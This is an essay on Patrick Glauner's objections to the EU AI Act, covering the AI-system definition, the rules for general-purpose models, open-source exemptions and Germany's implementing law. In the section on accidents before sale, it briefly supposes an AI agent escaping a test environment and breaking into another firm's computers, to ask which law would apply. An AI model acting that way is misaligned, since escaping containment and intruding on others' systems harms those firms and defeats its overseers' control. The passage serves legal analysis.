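# Patrick Glauner on the EU AI Act and its rules for general-purpose AI

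## The AI Act and Glauner's objections to the 2021 proposal

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets rules in almost every field for companies that develop or sell AI systems in the EU and for organisations that use them. Patrick Glauner, professor of artificial intelligence at the Deggendorf Institute of Technology in Bavaria, has argued since 2021 that the EU does not need such a law. He has made this case as an expert witness to the German parliament, the Bundestag, and once to German and French members of parliament together. He also runs a consulting business, and *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (Glauner, 2026), a written statement to the Bundestag, lists companies and governments among those he advises on AI and its regulation.

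The EU chose binding rules for AI, while most other regulators that addressed it issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. The European Commission, which alone can propose EU laws, published its draft on 21 April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, then spent three years amending it. OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through, in November 2022, and the legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators from the three institutions agreed on a text in December 2023 in closed talks called the trilogue. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May 2024 (European Union, 2024, preamble). The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The definition of an AI system and the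 bans applied first, from 2 February 2025.

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices outright, including some forms of manipulation and of social scoring. High-risk systems are either part of a product, such as a medical device, or used in a listed field, such as recruitment or welfare benefits. Their providers have to meet documentation and testing requirements before they sell them. Another group has only transparency duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The rest have none of these duties, and they are "the vast majority of systems" according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). However, Article 4 originally obliged every company that used AI, even for ordinary office work, to train its staff in it. The Commission later moved to soften that duty.

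### The argument for sectoral law

Glauner gave evidence on 6 May 2021, fifteen days after the draft came out, to a joint session of the EU affairs committees of the Bundestag and the French National Assembly. He developed it into a book chapter, *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022). In it, he concludes that existing law makes the regulation unnecessary, except possibly for a few novel uses. He adds that the regulation would make AI in safety-critical fields such as healthcare almost impossible in the EU and would strengthen American and Chinese firms.

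Glauner starts from existing safety law, most of which is vertical, or sectoral, with separate rules for aircraft, nuclear power and medicine. Under such rules, an authority examines the whole system and what could go wrong with it, largely regardless of whether the engineers used hardware, software or both. AI is usually a small part of the system. If a manufacturer puts a component that learned from data into an aircraft, the aviation rules still apply to that aircraft. A horizontal law regulates the component again, in every field at once, although most uses of AI are harmless. Glauner expects authorities to disagree over who is responsible, and companies to face duplicate or contradictory demands, for instance in automated lending. He therefore argues that new rules should cover only new uses that existing law does not cover. He also points out that many popular AI methods belong to signal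 processing as well, which nobody has ever tried to regulate across all its uses.

Robert Kilian, head of the testing company CertifAI and a board member of the German AI Association, gave some support to the lending example when he appeared with Glauner before the Bundestag's digital committee on 15 May 2024. According to the Bundestag's verbatim record, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), he said that German risk-management rules had for some years required every bank to validate and test the AI systems in its credit-risk models. Sectoral law therefore already covered AI in at least one field before the Act. Kilian concluded that the financial regulator should supervise AI in banking under the Act. He did not conclude, as Glauner did, that the Act was superfluous.

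Glauner would also write prohibitions without mentioning AI, since someone may later do the same harm by other means. He applied this to deepfakes in early 2026 at a press briefing of the Science Media Center, a German press office for science. He argued that people have manipulated photographs since photography began, so if the criminal law has a gap, parliament can close it for all kinds of forgery. He had once suggested to members of parliament in Berlin that the duty to label AI-generated texts could become a general duty to declare any text one did not write oneself. The members would then have had to begin their speeches by disclosing that their staff had written them, and he conceded that such a proposal is unpopular.

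Outside analysis supports part of this. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, compared the two draft bans on manipulation with the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices and found that they added little to it. But they thought the bans were far too narrow, while Glauner thought they were too broad. He had warned that Article 5 might forbid even a search engine that runs on an unrepresentative database. The draft covered subliminal techniques used to distort a person's behaviour, and only if physical or psychological harm was likely. The operator of a search engine with skewed data has no such purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius have the better reading here, and by 2026 Glauner himself was telling companies that the prohibitions were manageable and no reason to avoid AI.

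Their comparison also produced a point against Glauner. The directive on commercial practices regulates use, so it applies once a trader manipulates somebody. The draft Act also prohibited selling a manipulative system, for example to an oppressive regime. A law that covers only uses is hard to apply to the supplier. At the Science Media Center briefing, Philipp Hacker, professor of law at the European University Viadrina, gave the current example of thousands of models made specifically for sexualised deepfakes and available to anyone on open platforms. It is hard to separate the tool from its use in such models, and Hacker would ban them. He would not ban every model that is merely capable of producing such pictures, because practically all image generators would then have to leave the EU market. Glauner expects that kind of result when a law targets the tool.

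### The definition of an AI system

A law on aircraft can do without a definition of AI, whereas a law on AI in every field depends on one. Glauner's paper begins with this difficulty. Neither science nor industry has an exact and generally accepted definition, because AI overlaps with statistics and other fields. The Commission's draft got around this with a list. Under its Article 3(1), software was an AI system if it met two conditions:

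- its makers had developed it with at least one of the techniques in Annex I;
- it could, for objectives set by humans, generate outputs "such as content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" that influence its surroundings.

Annex I listed machine learning, logic-based methods, and "Statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods". Glauner argues that this list makes almost all existing and future software "AI". Even a program that calculates the mean of some numbers would qualify, because the mean is a statistical procedure. He infers that every company would face unforeseeable risks as soon as it used or developed software of any kind.

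The example is a good one, but the inference goes too far because it uses only the condition about techniques. One can argue about whether a bare average on a screen influences anything, although this is a weak filter, since an average can easily serve as a prediction. More importantly, software that met the definition still carried no high-risk duties unless its use was on the list. An accountant who averaged monthly sales would have been using "AI" but would not have had to do anything about it. The draft's breadth would have been a burden in high-risk fields such as recruitment. If an employer's spreadsheet averaged job applicants' test marks and ranked them, a calculation that can be done by hand might have triggered the full documentation and registration requirements.

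The legislators dropped the list of techniques. Under the final Article 3(1), an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Recital 12, which explains the definition, distinguishes AI from simpler traditional software and from systems that only carry out rules written by people. To count as inference, the processing must go beyond basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling. The new wording also resolves a smaller objection in Glauner's paper, that the draft covered only software and so would have excluded an AI system built purely in hardware. The term "machine-based" covers both.

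The European Commission deals with almost exactly his example in its guidelines, which first appeared in February 2025 and in their formal version that July. Software that calculates a population average from a survey is basic data processing and falls outside the Act, as does a dashboard that shows average sales per region. The Commission also excludes averages used as forecasts, such as a program that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's mean, or one that always predicts the historical average price of a share. The employer's spreadsheet would presumably be excluded as well, because it only follows a rule that a person wrote. The mean example is therefore out of date as an objection to the law in force. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority, but a court would have to read the definition contrary to recital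 12 to include simple averages.

The definition is now unclear for methods one step more complex than an average. Logistic regression, a long-established statistical method, fits weights to past cases to estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay. It learns from data, which suggests that it is AI, yet the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression in a paragraph on systems that fall outside the definition. It says that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use can be a sign of this. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, objected at once. Its *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that the explanation contradicts recital 12, under which the ability to infer takes a system beyond basic data processing, and that a method's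 age should be irrelevant. On the ICCL's reading, the Act covers logistic regression when an authority uses it to decide who gets benefits. An agency that scores people this way cannot tell from the guidelines whether it has high-risk duties or none.

The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, wording almost unchanged from the annex Glauner criticised. But a few paragraphs later it excludes a chess program that uses minimax, a textbook search method.

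At the 2026 Science Media Center briefing, Glauner complained that the Act's definition of an AI system had changed several times between drafts and that computer scientists would never have come up with the final version. A legal commentary he had helped to write needed 20 to 30 pages to explain those few lines. Legal commentaries are always long, so the page count is weak evidence, but people who disagree with him about the Act also criticise the definition. Christiane Wendehorst, professor of civil law in Vienna and scientific director of the European Law Institute, took part in the early work on the Act and defends its approach. She told the same briefing that the definition was completely unclear. The legislators had taken it from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich industrial countries, which never meant it to fix the scope of a law. In her view the Commission's guidelines made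 matters worse, because they constantly contradict themselves and show the influence of lobbying. Practising lawyers are milder in their criticism. The Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) describes a definition that leaves many questions open, which recital 12 does not completely resolve.

All this supports Glauner's structural argument more than his example of the mean now does. A single law for AI in all fields has to define AI, and the EU has tried twice to define it and once to explain the definition. How much this matters in practice is less clear. A large neural network clearly meets the definition. The doubtful cases are older and simpler methods, and they have consequences only in the prohibited, high-risk and transparency categories. But some of those methods are used to sort people in high-risk fields, where certainty is valuable.

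### The case for a horizontal law

Kilian Groß, who headed the Commission's AI policy unit, made the official case for the Act to the Bundestag committee in May 2024, six days before the Council's vote. He described the Act as product law that covers all fields and is strictly risk-based, so regulation should never go further than the risk. It is meant to set limits and also to create a single market in which companies can develop and use AI. As with ordinary product safety law, a provider meets one set of requirements and can then sell the system in every member state. National parliaments may still restrict certain uses, such as facial recognition in public places, but they may not add conditions for putting a product on the market.

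The single market is a serious argument for a horizontal law, and Glauner does not really engage with it in his 2021 paper. He evidently values a harmonised market, since in his 2026 statement he praised the German bill that implements the Act for respecting it by adding no national requirements. In his paper he cites two German business associations that preferred sectoral rules or thought a horizontal law impracticable. At the 2024 hearing, however, Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the German Startup Association welcomed a comprehensive legal framework in principle and asked above all for uniform rules, since most founders aim at the European market from the beginning. Glauner could answer that the EU can harmonise one sector at a time. That works where EU product law already exists, as it does for medical devices. In a field without such law, each country could go on writing its own rules for AI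 until the EU legislated.

Wendehorst defends the Act's risk tiers, arguing that legislators should be strict where the risk to fundamental rights, health or safety is high and hold back where it is low. She considers the product-safety model good or at least workable, although many of her colleagues do not, and she rejects the claim that the Act is a regulatory monster that prevents AI development in Europe. Her argument answers one of Glauner's complaints: if most uses of AI are harmless, the Act mostly leaves them alone. It also shows that half of the Act already follows his slogan about regulating uses and not the tool, since a system in a listed field becomes high-risk because of what people use it for.

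Even with its tiers, the Act still overlaps with other laws, and Wendehorst lists poor coordination with them, especially with data protection law, among its main faults. For some products, the EU has moved partly towards Glauner's position. Kilian told the Bundestag committee that the legislators have to work the Act's high-risk principles into the existing rules for cars, ships and aircraft. Glauner's aircraft example is therefore a weaker objection to the final Act than it sounds.

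The two sides disagree mainly about whether existing law leaves gaps that only a general law can close. Glauner told the committee in 2024 that AI does not operate in a legal vacuum, and in 2026 he said that the EU should have asked at the outset where the gap was. That is a fair question, but his favourite examples, aviation and nuclear power, make it look easier than it is, because specialised authorities already examine the equipment in those fields. Hiring software and benefit scoring have no obvious equivalent authority. Glauner mentions anti-discrimination law as a protection, but it mostly helps people after they have been discriminated against, and a rejected applicant first has to find out that software sorted the applications. Lina Ehrig of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations told the committee about a similar problem with private video surveillance. She said that people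 have rights against it under data protection law but can hardly ever exercise them, and that it regularly tops the data protection authorities' complaint statistics. She also credited the Act with a new right to an explanation of AI decisions.

A hiring law could close such a gap without mentioning AI. It could require the same checks for every selection method, which would catch a biased questionnaire as well as a biased algorithm. This would fit Glauner's principle better than the Act does, but each field of this kind would need a separate law. To show that few such laws are necessary, he would have to go through the fields and set out what the rules in each already require of software that learns from data. His 2021 paper names sectors but does not do this. Groß gave the committee principles but no list of gaps.

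Glauner has always accepted that new uses of AI may need new rules, and he told the committee that these should be specific to each sector if possible. General-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, are the hardest case for that position because they belong to no sector.

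## The rules for general-purpose models

The April 2021 draft had no rules for models that can do many tasks. It classed AI systems by their intended purpose, but a chatbot that can both draft a job advert and explain a blood test has no particular purpose. *Regulierung von Large Language Models in DSA und AIA-E*, a German legal analysis, found that the draft did not directly address large language models, the type of model behind ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos argued that the Act's risk-based approach was too limited for such systems.

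### How the rules entered the law

The Council had noticed the gap before ChatGPT came out. In November 2021 it was discussing a text that left general-purpose systems largely outside the Act. By December 2022 it instead wanted to apply many of the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that someone might use in a high-risk field. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, told the Bundestag in May 2023 that proposals still ranged from complete exclusion to a separate legal status.

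Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023), in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, objected that under the Council's version, a chatbot's developer would have had to manage the risks of countless possible uses, including ones nobody would ever try. Only the largest companies could have afforded that.

In June 2023 Parliament proposed a separate status for "foundation models", as most people then called them, with duties for their developers. Spain, which chaired the Council, later suggested two tiers, with light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. In November France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation through codes of conduct instead. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, also wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two tiers. On 7 December, with the final trilogue still running,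 Philipp Hacker told a Science Media Center briefing (2023) that the negotiators seemed to have found a compromise on foundation models. The final agreement kept the two tiers. The evidence for Glauner's view of these negotiations comes from his later remarks, beginning with the Bundestag hearing of May 2024.

### What Articles 51 to 55 require

Since 2 August 2025, companies that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had four duties under Article 53. Models already on the market have until August 2027. The provider has to:

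- document how it trained and tested the model, and show this to the authorities on request;
- tell companies that build the model into their products what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets rights holders refuse the automated analysis of their works;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Under Article 54, a provider from outside the EU also has to appoint a representative inside it.

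Article 51 creates the upper tier, for models with systemic risk. A model belongs there if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that it does once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For a language model, engineers usually estimate this number as

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That makes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. Under Article 52 the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may in turn place a smaller model in the upper tier.

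Article 55 also requires providers in this tier to test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

These terms are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice for the Commission that spells them out. It came out in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the upper tier and names four risks that providers must always examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused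 to sign. A company that does not sign still has the legal duties and must show in some other way that it fulfils them.

The Commission could not punish anyone under these rules for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, examine models itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, is responsible for this work. Kilian Groß, the Commission official at the 2024 hearing, expected the office to have about 100 staff by the end of 2025, according to the Bundestag record.

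### Is the Act too long and already outdated?

Glauner opened his statement at that hearing by saying that the Act had grown from 120 pages in the first draft to 450 in the final version. Both figures are roughly right, but they come from different layouts. The larger one fits the widely spaced typescript on which Parliament voted in March 2024. The EU's Official Journal later printed the same law on 144 pages. Counting provisions gives a better comparison and shows growth that was large but far from fourfold. The Act went from 85 articles to 113, from 89 explanatory recitals to 180, and from nine annexes to thirteen. The chapter on general-purpose models accounts for only six of the articles.

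Glauner's main objection was that the Act is outdated from the moment it passes, because AI applications and methods keep changing. He is critical of how generative AI was missing from the first draft and then gained great weight in the Act. At the Science Media Center briefing in 2026, he said more generally that a legislator who regulates AI specifically is never up to date.

Others share his concern. Christiane Wendehorst, who otherwise defends the Act's approach, told the same briefing that it might not be future-proof. The legislators had changed the draft after ChatGPT was released, and she wondered whether those changes would be adequate for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. FCCR (2026), a position paper from a regulation centre at the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management, describes the failure to foresee large language models as a prime example of reactive lawmaking.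 It presents the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments, as an admission that the approach has failed.

But the speed of technology only partly explains why the Commission's 2021 draft missed general-purpose models. Glauner said at the 2026 briefing that such models had existed before ChatGPT and were perhaps just less popular. OpenAI had presented GPT-3 in 2020, a year before the draft. The Commission missed these models mainly because it had built its categories around intended uses, and Glauner also recommends regulating uses. A purely use-based law would have missed them too, no matter how quickly parliament passed it.

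The final Act is also somewhat adaptable. Under Article 51(3), the Commission may change the computing threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, although Parliament or the Council can veto the change. Developers get more ability out of the same number of operations every year, so the threshold will need updating to keep identifying the most capable models. But the Commission cannot use a delegated act to create a new duty or category. If agents turn out to need their own rules, the EU will have to go through the full legislative procedure again.

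For larger corrections, Article 112 requires the Commission to review the Act and report to Parliament and the Council, using information from the member states. Glauner cited the article as proof that even the Act demands monitoring, but he mistakenly said that it obliges the member states to review their supervisory structures every four years. The actual timetable supports his case better than his description does, because the yearly check covers only the prohibitions and the list of high-risk uses, and the first report on the whole Act is not due until August 2029. Janeba (2024), writing as chair of a scientific board that advises the German government, urged Berlin to ensure that the evaluation is well prepared, above all on how the Act affects the market shares of European providers. In his 2026 statement, Glauner asked for continuous evaluation and for the EU to question the Act fundamentally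 in the Omnibus.

### Open-source projects

Glauner's most concrete objection concerns open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download, use and change. Volunteers do much of the work on these projects, sometimes together with companies, and have little money for it. The Act makes high demands on general-purpose models, and a developer who lacks the resources to meet them breaks the law. He concluded that the duties would prevent open-source development, where he saw much of the innovation. He told the committee that exemptions and regulatory sandboxes would not be enough, and suggested using public money to pay for the required checks.

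The worry was common in 2023. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes training data, warned in *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* that the planned requirements for foundation models could stifle open-source research. Parliament's text gave grounds for this worry, since the version two committees had just adopted generally exempted open-source components but not foundation models, as Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* (2023) noted. Others resisted a broad exemption. ALLAI's *AIA Trilogue Topics* argued for keeping open source within the risk-based rules and pointed out that some open-source developers already forbid uses of their code that violate human rights.

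The negotiators then changed the text so that, under Article 53(2), providers of open-source models do not have to produce the documentation for authorities or for other companies. The other two duties, the copyright policy and the summary of training content, still apply. To qualify, providers must publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets everyone use, modify and share it. They may not charge for the model. Models with systemic risk are not exempt. Boecker (2024) points out in *FOSS in der KI Verordnung* that Article 2(12) separately exempts open-source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties.

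Of the remaining duties, those for the upper tier will hardly ever concern volunteers, because they cannot afford to train a model with 10^25 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training AI in 2024, manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. By a rough calculation, reaching 10^25 therefore takes around seven million chip-hours, or some 14 million dollars at two dollars an hour. The lower tier is more likely to affect them. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that it will normally treat a model as general-purpose from 10^23 operations if it can generate language, images or video. At the same prices that costs about 140,000 dollars, which a university group or a well-supported volunteer project could raise. Such a group would need a copyright policy and a summary of its data, which takes real work, particularly for data collected from all over the web, but is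 far from a prohibition. Volunteers who only adapt an existing model usually avoid even these duties, because under the guidelines they count as its provider only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

So the objection was good against Parliament's 2023 text but is much weaker against the final Act. It now applies mainly to companies that publish large models. Meta would have the full duties for an open model the size of Llama 3.1, and a model's risks are hard to reduce once thousands of people have copies. A start-up that gives its weights away but wants to earn money from them may also lose the exemption. Janeba's letter recommended that Germany apply the open-source rules generously to support innovation.

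Hacker (2023), by contrast, thinks the Act leaves too much out. *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* lists basic safety standards for every model and measures to address the risks of open source among the omissions. It uses Mixtral as an example, an open model, capable for its size, that the French start-up Mistral released two days after the political deal. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards, whether volunteers or a corporation made the model.

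Glauner also suggested that commercial competitors might have wanted rules that hurt open source and might have influenced the legislation to get them. He said someone would have to examine this, and offered no evidence himself. The motive is plausible. At Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act* (2024), a briefing with Hacker and the computer scientist Björn Ommer, the panel heard that compliance costs are no problem for developers of foundation models but a real hurdle for small firms. However, most of the known lobbying sought to weaken the rules. *Time* magazine published documents in June 2023 showing that OpenAI had asked the Commission not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk in themselves. Jascha Bareis, in *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, also describes large companies working against the rules. If anyone did lobby to burden open source, the exemption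 in Article 53(2) suggests that they largely failed.

At the hearing, Glauner also predicted that OpenAI would sooner or later be unable to keep up with open-source innovation. By December 2026 this had not happened. The best models with published weights come from China and are some months behind the leading closed models, including OpenAI's. That gap is small and he gave no date, so the prediction could still come true. But well-funded companies made those models, so their success is little evidence of what the volunteers he wanted to protect can achieve.

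### Can sectoral law reach the developer?

The best argument for Articles 51 to 55 is that the developer of a general-purpose model has the training data and the means to correct the model's faults. Suppose a hospital, a bank and a recruitment agency all build products on the same model, and it gives worse assessments of women's symptoms, credit and careers than of men's. Under sectoral law, three authorities would each examine one product. Each might find the fault in its own field, but the developer, who could correct it, sells neither medical devices nor loans. Without rules for the developer, the hospital would have to persuade a much larger company to explain its model.

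Hacker and colleagues therefore proposed three layers of rules: minimum standards for all large generative models, high-risk duties for those who use them in high-risk fields, and a duty to cooperate along the chain from developer to user. Hacker (2023) also presented a three-level scheme to the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2023. The scheme is fairly close to Glauner's position, since Hacker and colleagues wanted the law to concentrate on concrete high-risk applications and much less on the pre-trained model. They disagree with him about the minimum standards.

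Glauner could reply that general law already applies to developers. Wendehorst told the 2026 briefing about a supporting case, in which a Munich court found that an AI company had infringed copyright by training a model on song lyrics, which the model then reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court saw a possible infringement in both the model itself and its output. The judgment was not yet final, but it relied on ordinary copyright law alone. Article 53 only requires the company to have a copyright policy. The EU's revised product liability directive, another example of general law, treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026.

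Both laws cover every sector, though, so they support the case for technology-neutral law better than the case for sectoral law. They also rely on people who have suffered damage to go to court. That works for a songwriter but works badly for a risk such as a model that helps people attack a power grid, where one would want somebody to test the model beforehand.

### Accidents before a model is sold

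Such a risk can also arise before a model goes on sale. For example, an AI agent could get out of a company's test environment and break into another firm's computers.

It is unclear whether the Act would apply. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition. However, Article 55 obliges providers to deal with systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. This wording would make little sense if everything before the sale were exempt. Much would depend on whether the agent ran on a model that the company already sold in the EU or on an unreleased one.

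The case is awkward for Glauner under either reading. No sectoral authority inspects an AI company's test environment, and criminal law on hacking generally requires intent, which is hard to show when nobody told the agent to break in. If Article 2(8) exempts such testing, the Act doesn't cover it either, and Glauner could cite this as further evidence that legislators regulate the AI of the past. But the remedy would be a wider rule for developers, which is the kind of law he opposes.

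### Glauner's proposals on supervision and labels

In 2026 Glauner also suggested using the Omnibus to merge two supervisors within the Commission, a proposal that takes the Act's existence for granted. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, while another part of the Commission supervises very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law. Nearly all of these services now run on AI, so he argued that keeping the supervisors separate would create duplicate structures.

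Hacker had just described a step in the same direction, the Omnibus proposal to make the AI Office responsible for AI systems in very large platforms and for high-risk systems based on general-purpose models. He thought this sensible, partly because national authorities were already asking the Commission how to handle such cases. He also argued that a single country that acts against an American provider is easier to threaten with tariffs than the EU as a whole. Wendehorst agreed too. A full merger would help less than it seems, since both units already belong to the same department of the Commission and a platform would still have to comply with two laws, though it would deal with only one office.

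Glauner's idea of a general duty to label any content that is not one's own goes further than the Act. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. AI-written texts on matters of public interest also need a label, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A politician who checks and publishes a speech drafted by a chatbot can therefore normally leave out the label, just like one whose staff wrote the speech, while Glauner would require a label in both cases.

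He is right that his version would be more honest about authorship, but it would also be much harder to enforce. A company can build a hidden mark into everything its image generator produces, but nobody can do the same for a speechwriter's work. At the briefing, Wendehorst doubted even the narrower duty. She asked whether making everybody label everything would reduce productivity, and whether the result was that important.

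## Putting the Act into practice

When Glauner addressed the Bundestag's digital committee in May 2024, the Act needed only the Council's vote. He said he was still firmly convinced that the EU did not need the law, but he spent most of his five minutes on how Germany should apply it. According to the Bundestag record, he wanted an implementation that favoured innovation, cost little and worked in practice. He also wanted it soon, because companies were already making investment decisions for years or decades ahead. He added that the Act was no law of nature and that legislators should monitor it permanently, adapt it where necessary and, if all else failed, repeal it.

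At a Science Media Center briefing in early 2026, the moderator asked Glauner for an example of the harm the Act does. He described companies that give up on AI because they fear that something might be forbidden, and said he tells them to go ahead. His opinion of the law had not changed, but this advice fits poorly with his 2021 paper, which gave managers good reason for that fear by warning that every company would face unforeseeable risks.

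### Checklists, experts and lawsuits

Glauner argues that companies cannot work through hundreds of pages of regulation and commentary, so each industry needs a checklist of a few pages. A company that had gone through the checklist might be 95% sure of complying, which would already help. At the briefing, he saw writing the checklists as a job for the industry associations. In his statement of 15 March 2026, he assigns that job to the authorities and also asks them for sector guidelines, examples from real projects and named contacts.

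Checklists would help most in easy cases. A company that uses a chatbot for office work could learn in minutes that it has hardly any duties. For a high-risk system, a checklist is a poor substitute for the harmonised technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the Act. Under Article 40, the authorities must presume that a system built to such a standard meets the corresponding requirements. An association's checklist gives no such protection, and the remaining 5% of doubt can be expensive when fines reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Robert Kilian of the German AI Association told the 2024 hearing that the standards had to be ready by autumn 2025 at the latest, but the standards bodies missed that date.

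The authorities also need people who understand the technology. Glauner complained at the briefing that the public sector usually pays IT experts at grade A13, like a grammar-school teacher, and often gives them only fixed-term contracts. He sounded more content in his March statement, because most of the posts planned in Germany belonged to the highest career track of the civil service, though that track starts at A13. The number of posts may be as much of a problem as the pay. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetzesentwurf der Bundesregierung zur Durchführung der Verordnung über Künstliche Intelligenz*, Kilian (2026) counts 43 posts at the main German authority, ten of them for general administration. Spain's AI agency has about 55 staff, although its task is slightly narrower and the country's AI industry is much smaller.

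Glauner expected state authorities to be slow, and in 2024 he considered private lawsuits a much greater danger than official bans. He had seen law firms advertise on LinkedIn with frightening scenarios and was sure that cases would follow, so he wanted the courts to build up AI expertise too. The Act does not give people harmed by AI a claim to damages, and the Commission has since withdrawn its proposed directive on AI liability. But Article 110 allows consumer organisations to bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, and competitors may try to sue under German competition law. It is too early to know how many will sue, because most of the duties they could sue over do not apply yet.

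A ban may well harm a small company more than a lawsuit would. Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026) explains that an appeal against an order about AI in a regulated product does not suspend the order, so a company may have to stop selling the product while the court decides. Kilian had warned that such a rule could bankrupt a company with only one product.

### The German implementing law

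The Act required member states to name their supervisors by 2 August 2025. Germany took almost a year longer, which Hacker attributed to the change of government. The Bundestag passed the implementing law on 11 June 2026, and it has been in force since 29 July.

Glauner told the committee in 2024 that no single AI authority could supervise every use of AI. AI is part of farm equipment and industrial machines, so supervisors have to understand these as well. He wanted the existing sectoral bodies to learn about AI and opposed putting data protection or consumer protection authorities in charge, because he doubted that Germany would stay competitive under them. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies lacked legal certainty even from one German state to the next.

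The government's bill largely followed this approach, and Glauner praises it in his 2026 statement for relying on existing authorities. The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy networks, supervises AI wherever no specialised body is responsible. The financial regulator BaFin covers banks and insurers, and other regulators remain responsible for the products they already oversee, such as cars. A coordination centre at the Network Agency advises them all.

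In the same statement, however, Glauner calls this fragmentation inherently problematic and cites the need for a coordination centre as proof. He writes that a start-up will ask which EU country to launch in first, and that a country with one clear point of contact is far more attractive than one where the company must first work out which authority is responsible and perhaps negotiate with several at once. Bitkom, the digital industry association, made a similar point when the cabinet approved the bill. Its *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026) describes a complex structure with widely spread responsibilities.

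These two wishes conflict, because sectoral expertise requires several authorities. The sectoral laws that Glauner prefers to the AI Act would divide supervision in much the same way and would have no coordination centre. This division causes little trouble for a bank that has dealt with BaFin for decades, but it is harder on a start-up that sells one product to banks, hospitals and schools. Glauner tries to reconcile the two wishes by proposing that the Network Agency act as the central contact for companies and write the checklists and guidelines jointly with the sectoral bodies.

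The final law partly achieves this. The Network Agency is the national contact point and runs a complaints office that forwards cases to the right authority. The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) lists the Bundestag's changes to the bill. The coordination centre must now also offer training and general guidance where needed, and the law provides for a committee of federal and state authorities.

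But as Simmons & Simmons point out, the law has no binding procedure for resolving disagreements between authorities over how to interpret the Act. Kilian had proposed one in which a lead authority, usually the Network Agency, would work out a common interpretation, and any state authority that departed from it would have to explain why. Without something like this, companies may get conflicting answers even if a central contact tells them whom to ask.

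The government must evaluate the structure within 18 months and again within three years, which fits Glauner's demand for constant monitoring. When the first evaluation falls due at the end of January 2028, the earliest high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months, so there will be little evidence of how well the authorities supervise them.

### Police, courts and data protection

Hacker also likes the use of sectoral bodies, but he objects to the German solution for AI in biometrics, law enforcement, justice and elections. He told the 2026 briefing that Article 74 assigns these fields to the data protection authorities. The German draft of 2025 gave them to a new independent chamber at the Network Agency instead. Hacker thought this might be illegal and warned that Germany was knowingly heading for infringement proceedings.

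Article 74(8) leaves more room than he suggested. A member state may choose another authority if it meets the same conditions as a data protection authority in law enforcement, above all independence. The final German law keeps the chamber and grants it "complete independence". Lawyers still disagree about whether that is enough. Simmons & Simmons report that the English wording arguably covers only authorities that already exist, while other language versions are more open. On the strict reading, the chamber's decisions about police AI might have no legal basis. Kilian welcomed the chamber because it can use the Network Agency's expertise and infrastructure.

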